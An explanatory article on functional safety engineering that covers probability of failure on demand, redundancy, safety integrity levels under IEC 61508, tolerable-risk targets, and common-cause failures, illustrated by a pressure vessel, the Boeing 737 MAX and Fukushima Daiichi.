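# Required reliability and independence of safety mechanisms in high-stakes automated systems

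## Safety functions and how their failures are measured

Chemical plants, railways, aircraft and nuclear reactors can kill people when something goes wrong, so their designers add equipment that intervenes when it does. Because that equipment can also fail, safety engineers must determine how reliable each protective mechanism needs to be and how likely several are to fail together. The part of safety engineering that deals with electrical, electronic and programmable equipment is called functional safety. Its main reference is IEC 61508, a standard first published by the International Electrotechnical Commission in 1998. Several industries have based their own standards on it. Most of the vocabulary can be introduced with the example of a vessel of gas under pressure.

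### A pressure vessel and its layers

Gas flows through a steel vessel, and a controller adjusts a valve to hold the pressure near a target. If a valve downstream closes unexpectedly, the gas cannot leave, and the pressure rises faster than the controller can correct it.

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), describes how a plant's defences respond to a pressure build-up of this kind. At a first threshold, an alarm sounds and an operator has some time to intervene by hand. At a higher threshold, an automatic shutdown system closes a valve on the inlet. This system consists of a pressure sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with the threshold, and the valve itself. If the pressure keeps rising, a relief valve opens mechanically, without electronics, and sends gas to a flare. If the relief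 valve also fails, the vessel or its pipework may leak and the gas may ignite. Gas detectors then trigger an emergency shutdown that cuts the electrical power to remove sources of ignition, and firefighting and evacuation follow.

A *safety function* is an action that brings a system to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard threatens. An example is closing the inlet when the pressure passes the threshold. A *safety layer* is any device, program or human action that engineers credit with preventing an accident or reducing its harm, so a relief valve and an operator's response to an alarm both count as layers.

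The controller is separate from these. It runs the vessel in normal operation, whereas protection acts only when normal operation has broken down. According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), analysts first assess the risk of the equipment together with its ordinary control system, and only then decide what protection to add. One reason to keep control and protection physically separate is that a controller fault can cause the pressure rise. If the shutdown relied on the controller's sensor, a false low reading could cause the controller to raise the pressure and also prevent the shutdown. Some industries cannot separate the two. Railway signalling uses the same equipment to control trains and keep them apart, so a control failure is already a loss of safety.

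Engineers also divide the layers by when they act. *Protection* acts before the hazardous event to prevent an accident, and *mitigation* acts after it to limit the harm. The hazardous event is the first significant occurrence that could grow into an accident if nobody dealt with it, which for the vessel is the escape of gas. NTNU's *Introduction*, a summary of the opening chapter of Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, measures protection by the fraction of dangerous occasions it stops and mitigation by the fraction of the damage it removes. A shutdown that stops nine pressure surges in ten has a risk reduction of 0.9, and a fire-fighting system that halves the expected damage has a risk reduction of 0.5.

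The boundary between protection and mitigation depends on the choice of event. NTNU lists relief valves under mitigation, while Lundteigen describes the relief valve as opening before any leak, which makes it protection. Neither is wrong, but an analyst has to choose the event before counting the layers on either side of it.

### Safe states and the two ways to fail

A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can be put and held so that the hazard cannot cause harm. The gas vessel is in a safe state when its inlet is closed and flow has stopped. The shutdown valve can bring the vessel to that state even without power, because a spring closes the valve when the power goes. Engineers call such a device fail-safe, but the term covers only particular foreseeable faults, such as a loss of power or of a sensor signal, and not a seized valve.

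Other systems cannot be made safe by switching everything off. A reactor needs its cooling water to keep circulating, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches an airport. Rausand notes in *System Reliability Theory* that in some situations a safe state exists only while something continuously controls the equipment. Lundteigen gives the example of a car airbag, whose safe state is "released" even though an airbag that fires during normal driving can make the driver lose control. Where no state is safe in every situation, she advises choosing the one that suits the most critical mode of operation.

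A protective device can fail in two ways. A *dangerous failure* stops the safety function from working, as when the inlet valve sticks open. A *safe failure* triggers the function unnecessarily, as when the valve closes although nothing is wrong. The classification depends on what the device is supposed to do, so a valve's failure to close would be safe if its safety function were to open.

### Waiting functions and continuous functions

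A *demand* is an occasion on which a safety function is needed. The vessel's shutdown may go years without one. If corrosion seizes the valve during that time, the failure stays hidden until somebody tests the valve or the pressure rises dangerously. Because such a function may already be broken when a demand comes, the relevant measure is its *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that it does not work on a randomly chosen demand.

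Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, derives the figure from two quantities: λ, the rate at which hidden dangerous failures occur, and τ, the time between tests. If λ is constant, the chance that the device has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small. The chance starts at zero just after a test and reaches about λτ just before the next one. Its average over the interval is the PFD:

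PFD ≈ λτ / 2

In her worked example, a shutdown valve has three hidden dangerous failures per million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours). Then λτ is about 0.026 and the PFD about 0.013, so the valve fails to close on roughly one demand in 76. Testing twice a year would halve the PFD. If the pressure runs away once in ten years, the valve fails to stop it about once in 760 years, and the relief valve must then handle it. The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden failure and that each repair leaves the valve as good as new. Real tests and repairs often fall short of this, which makes the true PFD higher.

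A function that acts all the time needs a different measure. NTNU's example is fly-by-wire, in which computers stand between the pilot's controls and the aircraft's control surfaces. A later NTNU chapter says that a dangerous failure of a continuous function produces the hazardous event almost immediately. The failure has no time to remain undetected, and there is no separate demand to wait for. Engineers therefore use the *dangerous failure rate*, the number of dangerous failures expected per hour.

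Some functions fall between these because they wait but get frequent calls, such as a sensor that stops a robot when a person steps within reach. IEC 61508 measures them by their failure rate too, and the valve example shows why. Suppose the pressure ran away 100 times a year. Multiplying by the PFD of 0.013 gives 1.3 failures to protect each year, yet the valve breaks only about once in 38 years. The multiplication overstates the failures because the first demand after a breakage reveals that the valve is broken. If somebody repairs the valve after each accident, accidents cannot happen more often than breakages, so the breakage rate is the figure that matters when demands are frequent. The standard sets the boundary between infrequent and frequent demands at one a year, a choice that Lundteigen suspects was somewhat pragmatic.

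Choosing the unit also takes some judgement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a failure rate for systems that actively control a dangerous process and a PFD for systems that stand by until needed, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. But they note that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may describe the danger better than a rate per hour.

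### Channels and the price of a second one

If a failure rate of one shutdown valve in 76 is too high, a designer can fit a second valve in the same pipe. Each valve is then a *channel*, one of several parts that can each perform the safety function alone. Because either valve can stop the flow, the pair is a *one-out-of-two system*, and gas gets through only if both fail.

If the two valves fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t is about (λt)², and the average over the test interval is (λτ)²/3. For the valves above, this comes to 0.00023, or one demand in about 4,300. Squaring the single valve's PFD would give 0.00017, which is a quarter too low, because averaging each valve separately ignores the fact that both are most likely to have failed at the same time, just before the annual test.

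Adding a second valve makes false trips more frequent. Lundteigen and Rausand show in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that when channels back each other up against dangerous failure, a false activation of any one of them is enough to stop the plant. If each valve closes by mistake once in ten years, the pair stops production about once in five years. The designer can reduce false trips by requiring both channels to activate before the plant shuts down, but then a failure of either one can block a necessary shutdown. Requiring two out of three channels to activate is a compromise. The table applies Lundteigen's formulas to channels with the valve's failure rate and a yearly test.

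| Channels that must act | Formula for the PFD | PFD | Does one false signal stop the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | λτ/2 | 0.013 | Yes |
| One out of two | (λτ)²/3 | 0.00023 | Yes, and two channels can give one |
| Two out of two | λτ | 0.026 | No |
| Two out of three | (λτ)² | 0.00069 | No |

False trips cost plant owners money. They can also reduce safety, because stopping and restarting a large plant without warning is risky.

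Some plants run two controllers, one that gives commands and a spare that takes over if a self-test finds a fault. Lundteigen treats this pair as a single channel for safety purposes. The spare mainly improves uptime, and it helps only with faults the self-test can find.

A shutdown needs a sensor and a logic unit as well as a valve, and when their individual PFDs are small, the PFD of the whole function is roughly their sum. With the failure rates in Lundteigen's example, a function with one of each has a PFD of about 0.018, most of it from the valve. Using three sensors of which two must agree, one logic unit and two valves lowers the PFD to 0.00075. More than half of that comes from the logic unit, which has no backup, so a third valve would reduce the total very little.

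### Random failures and systematic faults

All of these calculations assume that a device fails at an unpredictable time, as in a *random hardware failure*, where metal fatigues or a seal corrodes. Adding a second valve helps only because two valves that wear out separately are unlikely to both wear out within the same year.

A *systematic fault* is a mistake in specification, design, software or training that causes failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. Lundteigen's example is a pair of shutdown valves that fail to close because both have the same undersized actuator, the part that moves the valve. The second valve adds no protection against this fault, because if the first fails for this reason, the probability that the second also fails is 1 rather than 0.013.

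As an invented example, suppose the actuators are too weak for the strongest flows, and one demand in 200 brings a flow that strong. This fault alone then contributes 0.005 to the PFD of the pair, over twenty times the 0.00023 from random failures. A third identical valve would cut the contribution from random failures to about 0.000005 but leave the 0.005 unchanged. Reducing that would require finding the mistake and fitting stronger actuators.

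Software is the extreme case, since a program does not wear out and two copies contain the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the simple redundancy methods used to build reliable systems from unreliable parts do not address design faults. They are also skeptical of avoiding software by building the same function in hardware, because the hardware may be just as hard to get right if the function is just as complicated.

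A systematic fault still has a probability of causing a failure. The actuator fails every time the flow is strong enough, but nobody knows when the next strong flow will come. This probability therefore depends on the *operating profile*, the distribution of situations that the system meets in real use. The same valves might never fail this way on a pipeline with weaker flow. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about programs, whose reliability differs considerably from one user to another.

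In practice the two categories overlap. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to be the largest contributor to the failures that plants see. Manufacturers leave these faults out of their published failure rates, and maintenance crews often repair the damage without removing the cause, so the failure recurs. Plants therefore count these failures in the λ they estimate from experience. This is sensible for a single valve but hazardous for two, because using that λ in the formula (λτ)²/3 treats faults that both valves share as if they were independent. Analysts correct for this with a separate allowance for common-cause failure, in which several channels fail from one shared cause.

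### Reliability is not safety

The International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. It defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Because reliability is judged against a requirement, which can be wrong, a reliable device can still expose people to unacceptable risk.

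In a mild case described by Lundteigen, a smoke detector works perfectly but is installed where smoke never reaches it. It would pass a bench test, but it doesn't protect the people in the building.

A reliable device can also cause harm. Some chemical processes must run until the reaction is complete, because stopping them midway risks a runaway. If the gas vessel's shutdown were installed on such a process, it would close every valve at high pressure, exactly as specified. It could then cause an accident despite an excellent PFD, and making it more reliable would make the accident more likely. Conversely, a valve on the gas vessel that keeps slamming shut for no reason is very unreliable, but it is mostly a nuisance.

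For this reason a PFD cannot by itself establish that a plant is safe. Operators of hazardous systems set out the wider reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the vessel, they would have to argue that the analysts found the ways in which pressure can run away, that closing the inlet is the right response to each, and that the valves close quickly and reliably enough. The evidence would include test records, failure data, design reviews and the assumptions behind each number, such as the yearly test. The case applies only to the stated use, so a case for a vessel of natural gas doesn't cover a vessel containing a chemical reaction. It also needs a target, which somebody has to set by deciding how often a burst vessel is tolerable, given how many people work near it.

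## Deriving the required reliability from a tolerable risk

A *tolerable risk* is the frequency of a given harm that a society, regulator or operator accepts. In 2001, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, published a widely used set of limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The limits divide risks into three regions. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits of the activity, barring exceptional reasons. A risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable, and inspectors do not usually press for further reductions. A risk between the two limits is tolerable only if the company responsible has made it as low as is reasonably practicable (ALARP).

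| Yearly risk of death to one person | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident with 50 or more deaths at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year.

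HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, traces the scheme's three regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose the limit of one in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that miners, quarry and demolition workers and deep-sea fishermen already ran. Few workers face a risk that high. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about one in 13,000 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) combined, and one in 21,000 in construction. A plant could therefore expose its workers to almost thirteen times the risk of the farming group without exceeding the limit. In practice the ALARP duty does more than the limit to keep risk down.

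British law places that duty on companies, and HSE bases its guidance to inspectors on what the courts have required. A company may decline a further safety measure only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose that a burst vessel would kill five people, and that a second shutdown valve would cut the frequency of a burst from one in 100,000 a year to one in a million. The valve would save an average of 0.000045 lives a year, worth £45 at HSE's 2001 benchmark of about £1 million for preventing a death, or £1,350 over thirty years. Even if the company had to spend ten times the benefit, its limit would be £13,500, which may not pay for a large valve and its installation. Calculations like this seldom justify expensive equipment once accidents are rare. HSE relies heavily on established good practice instead, and expects companies to adopt it or do something at least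 as effective.

### From one person's risk to a target for one accident

HSE's limits for individuals cover everything at work that might kill a person in a year, but a shutdown function needs a target for one kind of accident. Companies therefore divide the total among the accidents that could happen on a site. Lundteigen reports that offshore oil and gas operators often tolerate the loss of a main safety feature, such as the escape routes, once in 10,000 years. They typically limit each type of event that could cause the loss to a tenth of that frequency.

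Targets also depend on how many people an accident would kill. In 2005 petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the vapour exploded. Industry and regulators then formed the Process Safety Leadership Group, which published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* in 2009. Under its risk matrix, a single accident scenario is broadly acceptable if its likelihood is below one in 100,000 a year for one death, one in a million for two to ten deaths, and one in ten million for 11 to 50 deaths.

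Suppose a burst of the gas vessel would kill two to ten people, and the operator aims for the broadly acceptable region. The tolerable frequency is then one in a million per year.

### The calculation

The usual method in the process industry is *layers of protection analysis* (LOPA), which the US Center for Chemical Process Safety developed. An analyst estimates how often the danger arises and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each existing layer fails.

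In the vessel, the pressure rises dangerously 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. The operator fails to deal with the alarm one time in ten, which leaves 0.02 pressure rises a year. The relief valve fails one time in 100. Without a shutdown function, the vessel would therefore burst 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5,000 years. That is 200 times the tolerable frequency, and the shutdown has to make up the difference:

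required PFD = tolerable accident frequency / frequency of demands that get past the other layers

required PFD = 0.000001 / 0.0002 = 0.005

The shutdown may fail on at most one demand in 200. The relief valve opens after the shutdown should have acted, but the order of the layers doesn't change the product.

The simplest shutdown function in the previous section, with one sensor, one logic unit and one valve, had a PFD of about 0.018 and would not be good enough. The version with three sensors and two valves had a PFD of 0.00075 and would easily meet the requirement. A cheaper option is to test the simple version every three months instead of every year, which would bring its PFD down to about 0.0045.

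Designers can also divide the required risk reduction among layers differently. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank exceeds its design limit once in five years and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years, so the layers together must reduce the frequency by a factor of 2,000. A single shutdown function with a PFD of 0.0005 could do this. A function with a PFD of 0.01 would be enough if a separate safety system failed no more than one time in 20.

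### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts required reliability figures into four bands called *safety integrity levels* (SILs). The PFD column applies to functions with infrequent demands, and the hourly rate applies to all others.

| SIL | PFD | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
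| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The vessel's shutdown, at 0.005, needs SIL 2. The result is sensitive to the inputs, as a few changes to the example show.

| Change to the vessel example | Required PFD | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 2 |
| Pressure rises twice as often | 0.0025 | 2 |
| Only one person would die | 0.05 | 1 |
| 11 to 50 people would die | 0.0005 | 3 |
| The operator cannot respond in time | 0.0005 | 3 |

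For a function that acts continuously, the failure rate replaces the demand frequency. Suppose the vessel had no shutdown function and controller failures were the only cause of dangerous pressure. With a separate alarm and the relief valve still in place, the controller could be allowed at most 0.001 dangerous failures a year. That is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which again falls in SIL 2. An ordinary controller falls far short of this. HSE accepts no claim lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in eleven years, for a control system that does not count as safety equipment.

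The PFD already gives the requirement, but Lundteigen explains that the levels also determine how much care goes into the design. A higher level brings stricter rules for software, tools, working procedures and hardware, and these rules address mistakes that the PFD calculation leaves out.

Some of the rules also protect against optimistic calculations. For example, under the standard's main route, a programmable controller in which 60 to 90 per cent of failures are either safe or quickly detected can serve alone only up to SIL 1. Even if the manufacturer's data imply that one controller would be enough for SIL 2, the function needs a second, so that it still works if either fails.

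A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to valve, so a "SIL 2 sensor" is only a sensor that suits a SIL 2 function. A function with a required PFD above 0.1 falls outside the scheme. If the required PFD is below 10⁻⁵, engineers treat it as unrealistic and redesign the plant. Some industries also rule out SIL 4, but many railway signalling functions meet it because few other layers could help reduce the risk.

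These bands come from the second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010. A third edition is nearly complete. Voting on Part 1, the general requirements, closes on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, which still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Part 1 will clarify how the standard applies to artificial intelligence, human factors and security. Genorma's *IEC 61508-5 ED3* lists only updated references and alignment with the other parts as changes to Part 5, which describes methods of setting SILs.

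### Which layers count

Each layer counted in the calculation lowers the reliability required of the shutdown, so analysts have an incentive to find as many as they can. The Process Safety Leadership Group allows a layer to be counted only if it is effective, independent and auditable.

An effective layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A high-pressure alarm with its own sensor doesn't qualify by itself, because somebody must know how to respond and have a working valve to close. At a fuel depot, sprinklers and foam get no credit against a vapour explosion, since they can't prevent it or protect people from the blast. Each layer must also work without help from the others.

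An independent layer shares no component with another layer or with the cause of the demand. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only under this condition, so a pressure sensor that served both the alarm and the shutdown would invalidate the vessel calculation. An auditable layer must allow regular checks that its performance has not declined. A valve needs a functional test, and an operator needs drills and training records.

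An operator's response can be credited with only a limited reduction in risk. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action on one demand in ten, even in a well-designed system. It accepts one in 100 at best, and only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking that they work. When the alarm reaches the operator through the ordinary control system, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* caps the credit for the whole response at a factor of ten. The 0.1 in the vessel example is therefore the lowest failure probability that can be assumed for an operator with an ordinary alarm.

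Sometimes an analyst cannot count an operator's response to an alarm as reducing the risk. HSL (2016), a presentation from HSE's laboratory, counts an operator's routine actions as part of the control system. If a worker causes an overflow by forgetting to stop a pump, an analyst may not be able to assume that the same worker will respond properly to the alarm a few minutes later.

The same applies to equipment. Suppose that controller failures cause half of the vessel's dangerous pressure rises, and that the alarm runs through the controller. When the controller fails, the operator may never hear the alarm. Without credit for the operator, these pressure rises contribute 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 potential bursts a year. The other half contribute 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The required PFD falls to 0.000001/0.0011, or about 0.0009, which moves the shutdown from SIL 2 into SIL 3.

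An analyst can also list too few causes. When HSE reviewed a sample of these analyses for fuel depots, it found that the lists of initiating events were incomplete and that companies may have underestimated how often their protection layers would have to act. Underestimating the demand rate makes the required PFD too lenient by the same factor. If the vessel's real demand rate were five times the estimate, a shutdown that exactly met the target of 0.005 would allow five times the tolerable number of bursts.

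### Crediting mitigation

Protection either prevents the burst or doesn't, so one multiplication is enough to find how often bursts occur. Mitigation can leave several outcomes, from a small fire to many deaths, which analysts track with an *event tree*. The tree begins with the hazardous event and branches at each mitigation measure, according to whether it works. Multiplying the event's frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of the outcome at its end.

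In Lundteigen's example a fire starts once in ten years. Firefighters fail to mobilise half the time, the sprinklers fail one time in 100, and the evacuation routes are blocked three times in ten. The worst outcome, with many deaths, requires all three failures:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00015 a year

Her diagram gives a tolerable frequency ten times smaller for this outcome, one in 100,000 a year, apparently by mistake. At that frequency, the sprinklers could fail on at most 0.00001/(0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.00067 of demands. They would need SIL 3, and a PFD of 0.01 would be far too high. The less severe outcomes have their own, looser targets, and the sprinklers have to meet the strictest of the resulting requirements.

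The probability at each branch depends on what has already happened. In a larger version of the tree, firefighters put out the fire nine times in ten if the fire detectors work, but only half the time if the detectors fail. A single average for the firefighters would hide that the worst cases begin with a failed detector.

Analysts can reduce the requirement further by crediting favourable circumstances. If escaping gas from the vessel ignited only one time in ten, the required PFD of the shutdown would rise from 0.005 to 0.05, and SIL 1 would be enough. The Process Safety Leadership Group declined to publish standard values for such circumstances because people tend to copy them without the caveats. It also warns against crediting evacuation too readily. An alarm may save one worker but not everyone at risk, and a procedure that sends staff to investigate a leak can put more people inside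 the vapour cloud when it ignites.

### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators derived their reliability target from the accident record. When they developed it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one serious system-caused accident per ten million flight hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sets out this derivation in its guidance on aircraft systems, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long used the same target.

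This total covers the whole aircraft, and a designer needs a figure for each failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

At this rate, a single aircraft flying continuously would have one such failure about every 114,000 years on average. Whether anyone can demonstrate so low a rate is a separate problem. The European guidance describes its figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft as arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended accident rate. The European rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a designer cannot meet them with one extremely reliable part.

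The figure looks less extreme for a fleet. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulates 90 million flight hours. Over that time, one failure condition at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of causing an accident. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the expected number of accidents would be nine. Most conditions have to be well below the limit for a widely used aircraft to have a good safety record. Because the limit applies to each flight hour, the number of tolerated accidents a year grows with traffic.

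### The Boeing 737 MAX

The limit of one in a billion applies only to failures that designers classify as catastrophic. "Hazardous" failures may occur up to once in ten million flight hours, and "major" failures up to once in 100,000. Classifying a failure too leniently therefore weakens the requirement by a factor of 100 or more, even if every later calculation is correct.

Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS to the 737 MAX airliner, which entered service in 2017. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so a single false reading could trigger it. Such readings led to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 157.

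Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a decision the US National Transportation Safety Board examined in a 2019 report on the assumptions behind the design. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it with ordinary controls, so an activation would add to their workload without endangering the aircraft. This assumption made the pilots a safety layer, but nobody assigned them a PFD.

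Boeing's classification allowed one false activation in 100,000 flight hours. If a crash from this cause is tolerable once in a billion flight hours, then by the vessel formula pilots can fail to recover at most one time in 10,000. For a well-trained plant operator, HSE accepts a failure probability no lower than one in 100. Airline pilots train more for emergencies than most plant operators do, so the comparison is rough, but one in 10,000 would need strong evidence. If pilots fail one time in 100, false activations can occur at most once in ten million flight hours, which is the limit for the "hazardous" class and a hundred times stricter than the limit Boeing applied.

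Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the Safety Board found that the tests reproduced only the stabiliser's movement. A false sensor reading also set off a control-column shaker and warnings about airspeed and altitude, and the crews had to deal with all of these at once. The fault that created the demand also made the pilots less likely to respond correctly. On the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. Two of the three crews known to have faced a false activation failed to recover. Three flights are too few to estimate a probability, but this result is very hard to reconcile with one failure in 10,000.

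Before the aircraft returned to service in the United States in late 2020, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and to limit how far and how often it could move the stabiliser. These changes made the aircraft's safety depend less on the pilots' response.

### Who decides what is tolerable

Critics can object that the tolerable frequency is a political choice, and that the arithmetic makes it look like an engineering result. The vessel calculation supports this objection. For an accident with two to ten deaths, the Process Safety Leadership Group's tolerable region extends from one in 10,000 to one in a million a year. Depending on where in that region a company sets its target, the shutdown's required PFD ranges from 0.5, which needs no SIL, to 0.005, which needs SIL 2. Few disputes about valve failure rates could change the required PFD by that factor of 100.

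HSE largely concedes the point. It says the boundaries result from deliberation and negotiation, and reflect "the value preferences of stakeholders" and what is practicable. It also accepts that they differ between societies and between peace and war. Its limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths derives from the case of the industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the risk to the people living nearby, and ministers judged it just tolerable after some improvements.

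Somebody decides what risk is tolerable whether or not anyone writes it down. A company that fits one valve instead of two has accepted some frequency of deaths, and publishing the figure lets other people see and dispute it. If one burst in a million years is tolerable and the other inputs are right, the shutdown needs a PFD of 0.005. People who reject that target can substitute their own and calculate a different requirement.

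This answers the charge of disguise only if companies treat the figures as open to argument. HSE calls them guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, not rigid benchmarks. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that practitioners often get them wrong. If a company writes "the tolerable frequency is one in a million" in a safety case without saying who chose that figure and why, its neighbours have no reasoning to dispute.

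Regulators also base much of the choice on past risks. HSE took its limit for workers from the most dangerous trades of the time, and aviation regulators took theirs from the accident rate of earlier airliners. People put up with these risks, perhaps because they had little say, but may not have agreed to them. When the public does get a say, it sometimes demands stricter controls than past accident rates would suggest. Four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. The historic death rate in such activities was low, but public consultation supported a type of licensing system that Britain normally reserves for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. The government introduced it in 1996.

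## Independence of safety layers and common-cause failure

The vessel calculation multiplies three failure probabilities: 0.1 for the operator's response to the alarm, 0.01 for the relief valve and 0.005 for the shutdown. The result is that all three fail together on one demand in 200,000. Demands come once every five years, so nobody will ever see enough of them to check this figure. It is correct only if the layers fail independently. If they tend to fail together, the vessel will burst more often than the company intended.

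### Four meanings of independence

Engineers and regulators use the word "independent" for four different things, and only one of them justifies the multiplication.

*Independence of failure* is a statement about probabilities. Two layers have it if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails, which is the same as saying that

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

*Physical and functional separation* means the layers are physically apart, share no components and do different jobs. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a safety system for the ATLAS particle detector at CERN that can bring equipment to a safe state without relying on the routine control system. *Separate development* means different people designed and built the layers. *Independent assessment* means someone who did not build a layer, such as a certification body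 or a regulator, has checked it.

Physical separation, separate development and outside assessment do not guarantee that safety layers fail independently, even when an inspector confirms that a company has arranged all three. Suppose a plant has two shutdown functions in separate buildings. A different firm designed each, and a third firm assessed both. Each function senses the pressure through a thin water-filled tube, which can freeze. One demand in 50 comes during a hard frost, when each function fails on three demands in ten. In other weather, each fails on four demands in 1,000.

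Each function then has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.01. If their failures were independent, the pair's PFD would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But 2% of demands occur during a frost, when each function fails with probability 0.3 and both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Frosts alone therefore add 0.02 × 0.09 = 0.0018 to the pair's PFD. The pair fails on about one demand in 550, roughly 18 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

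Neither function affects the other, and in any given weather their failures are independent. But both are more likely to fail in a frost. If one has failed, there is probably a frost, so the chance that the other has failed too rises from 1 per cent to 18 per cent. The assessor would find this dependence only by asking about cold weather.

### What layers can share

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, divides related failures into two types. In the first, an outside cause disables several parts at once, and in the second, the failure of one part causes another to fail.

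In aviation, single events have disabled all of an aircraft's engines or all of its hydraulic systems. In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and all four engines stopped. They restarted after the aircraft descended out of the cloud. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports that the industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three hydraulic systems. Each system had its own pumps and fluid reservoirs, but all three ran near that engine.

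The table lists the main things that layers can share. The aviation cases come from Downer, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Shared cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Sensor | An alarm and a shutdown read the same pressure sensor, which sticks at a low value. |
| Power or fuel | A leak emptied the tanks of an Airbus A330 in August 2001, and both engines stopped. |
| Environment | Volcanic ash stopped all four engines of the Boeing 747. |
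| Maintenance | The same staff left the sealing rings off the oil lines of all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011. |
| Specification | A 20-pound swan threatens every engine built to withstand birds of up to 4 pounds, whoever designed it. |
| Management | To save money, a company postpones the tests of every valve on the site. |

An analyst can find a shared sensor on the plant's drawings, but shared maintenance appears only in the work schedule. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine, which removes one such link between the engines. A shared specification is harder to deal with, because separate teams working from the same document can build the same mistake into their equipment or software.

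### Fukushima Daiichi

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps still need electricity. At the Fukushima Daiichi power station on Japan's coast, this electricity came from external lines, with emergency diesel generators to take over if those lines failed. Batteries supplied the instruments and some controls.

When an earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, units 1 to 3 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station were running and shut down automatically. The *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report*, published by the station's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), recounts that the station lost all external power, but its backup diesel generators initially worked as designed and supplied the power the reactors needed.

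Then a tsunami about 13 metres high, by TEPCO's estimate, flooded the whole area around the main buildings of Units 1 to 4. Tokai University (2025) lists both emergency generators at each of Units 1, 2 and 3 as lost. An International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) engineer quoted in Law in Action's *Unthinkable* explained that the generator rooms were low and close to the sea. Water also reached some of the batteries and the switchgear that connected generators to the plant. Units 1 and 2 lost battery power too, so their operators no longer knew the state of the safety systems. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. At Units 5 and 6, where the ground was three metres higher, one generator kept working and supplied both reactors.

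Adding more generators in the same basements would have made no difference. The flood and the need for backup power were also not independent. The earthquake that cut the external power also caused the tsunami, so the backup was most likely to fail in the kind of event that would require it.

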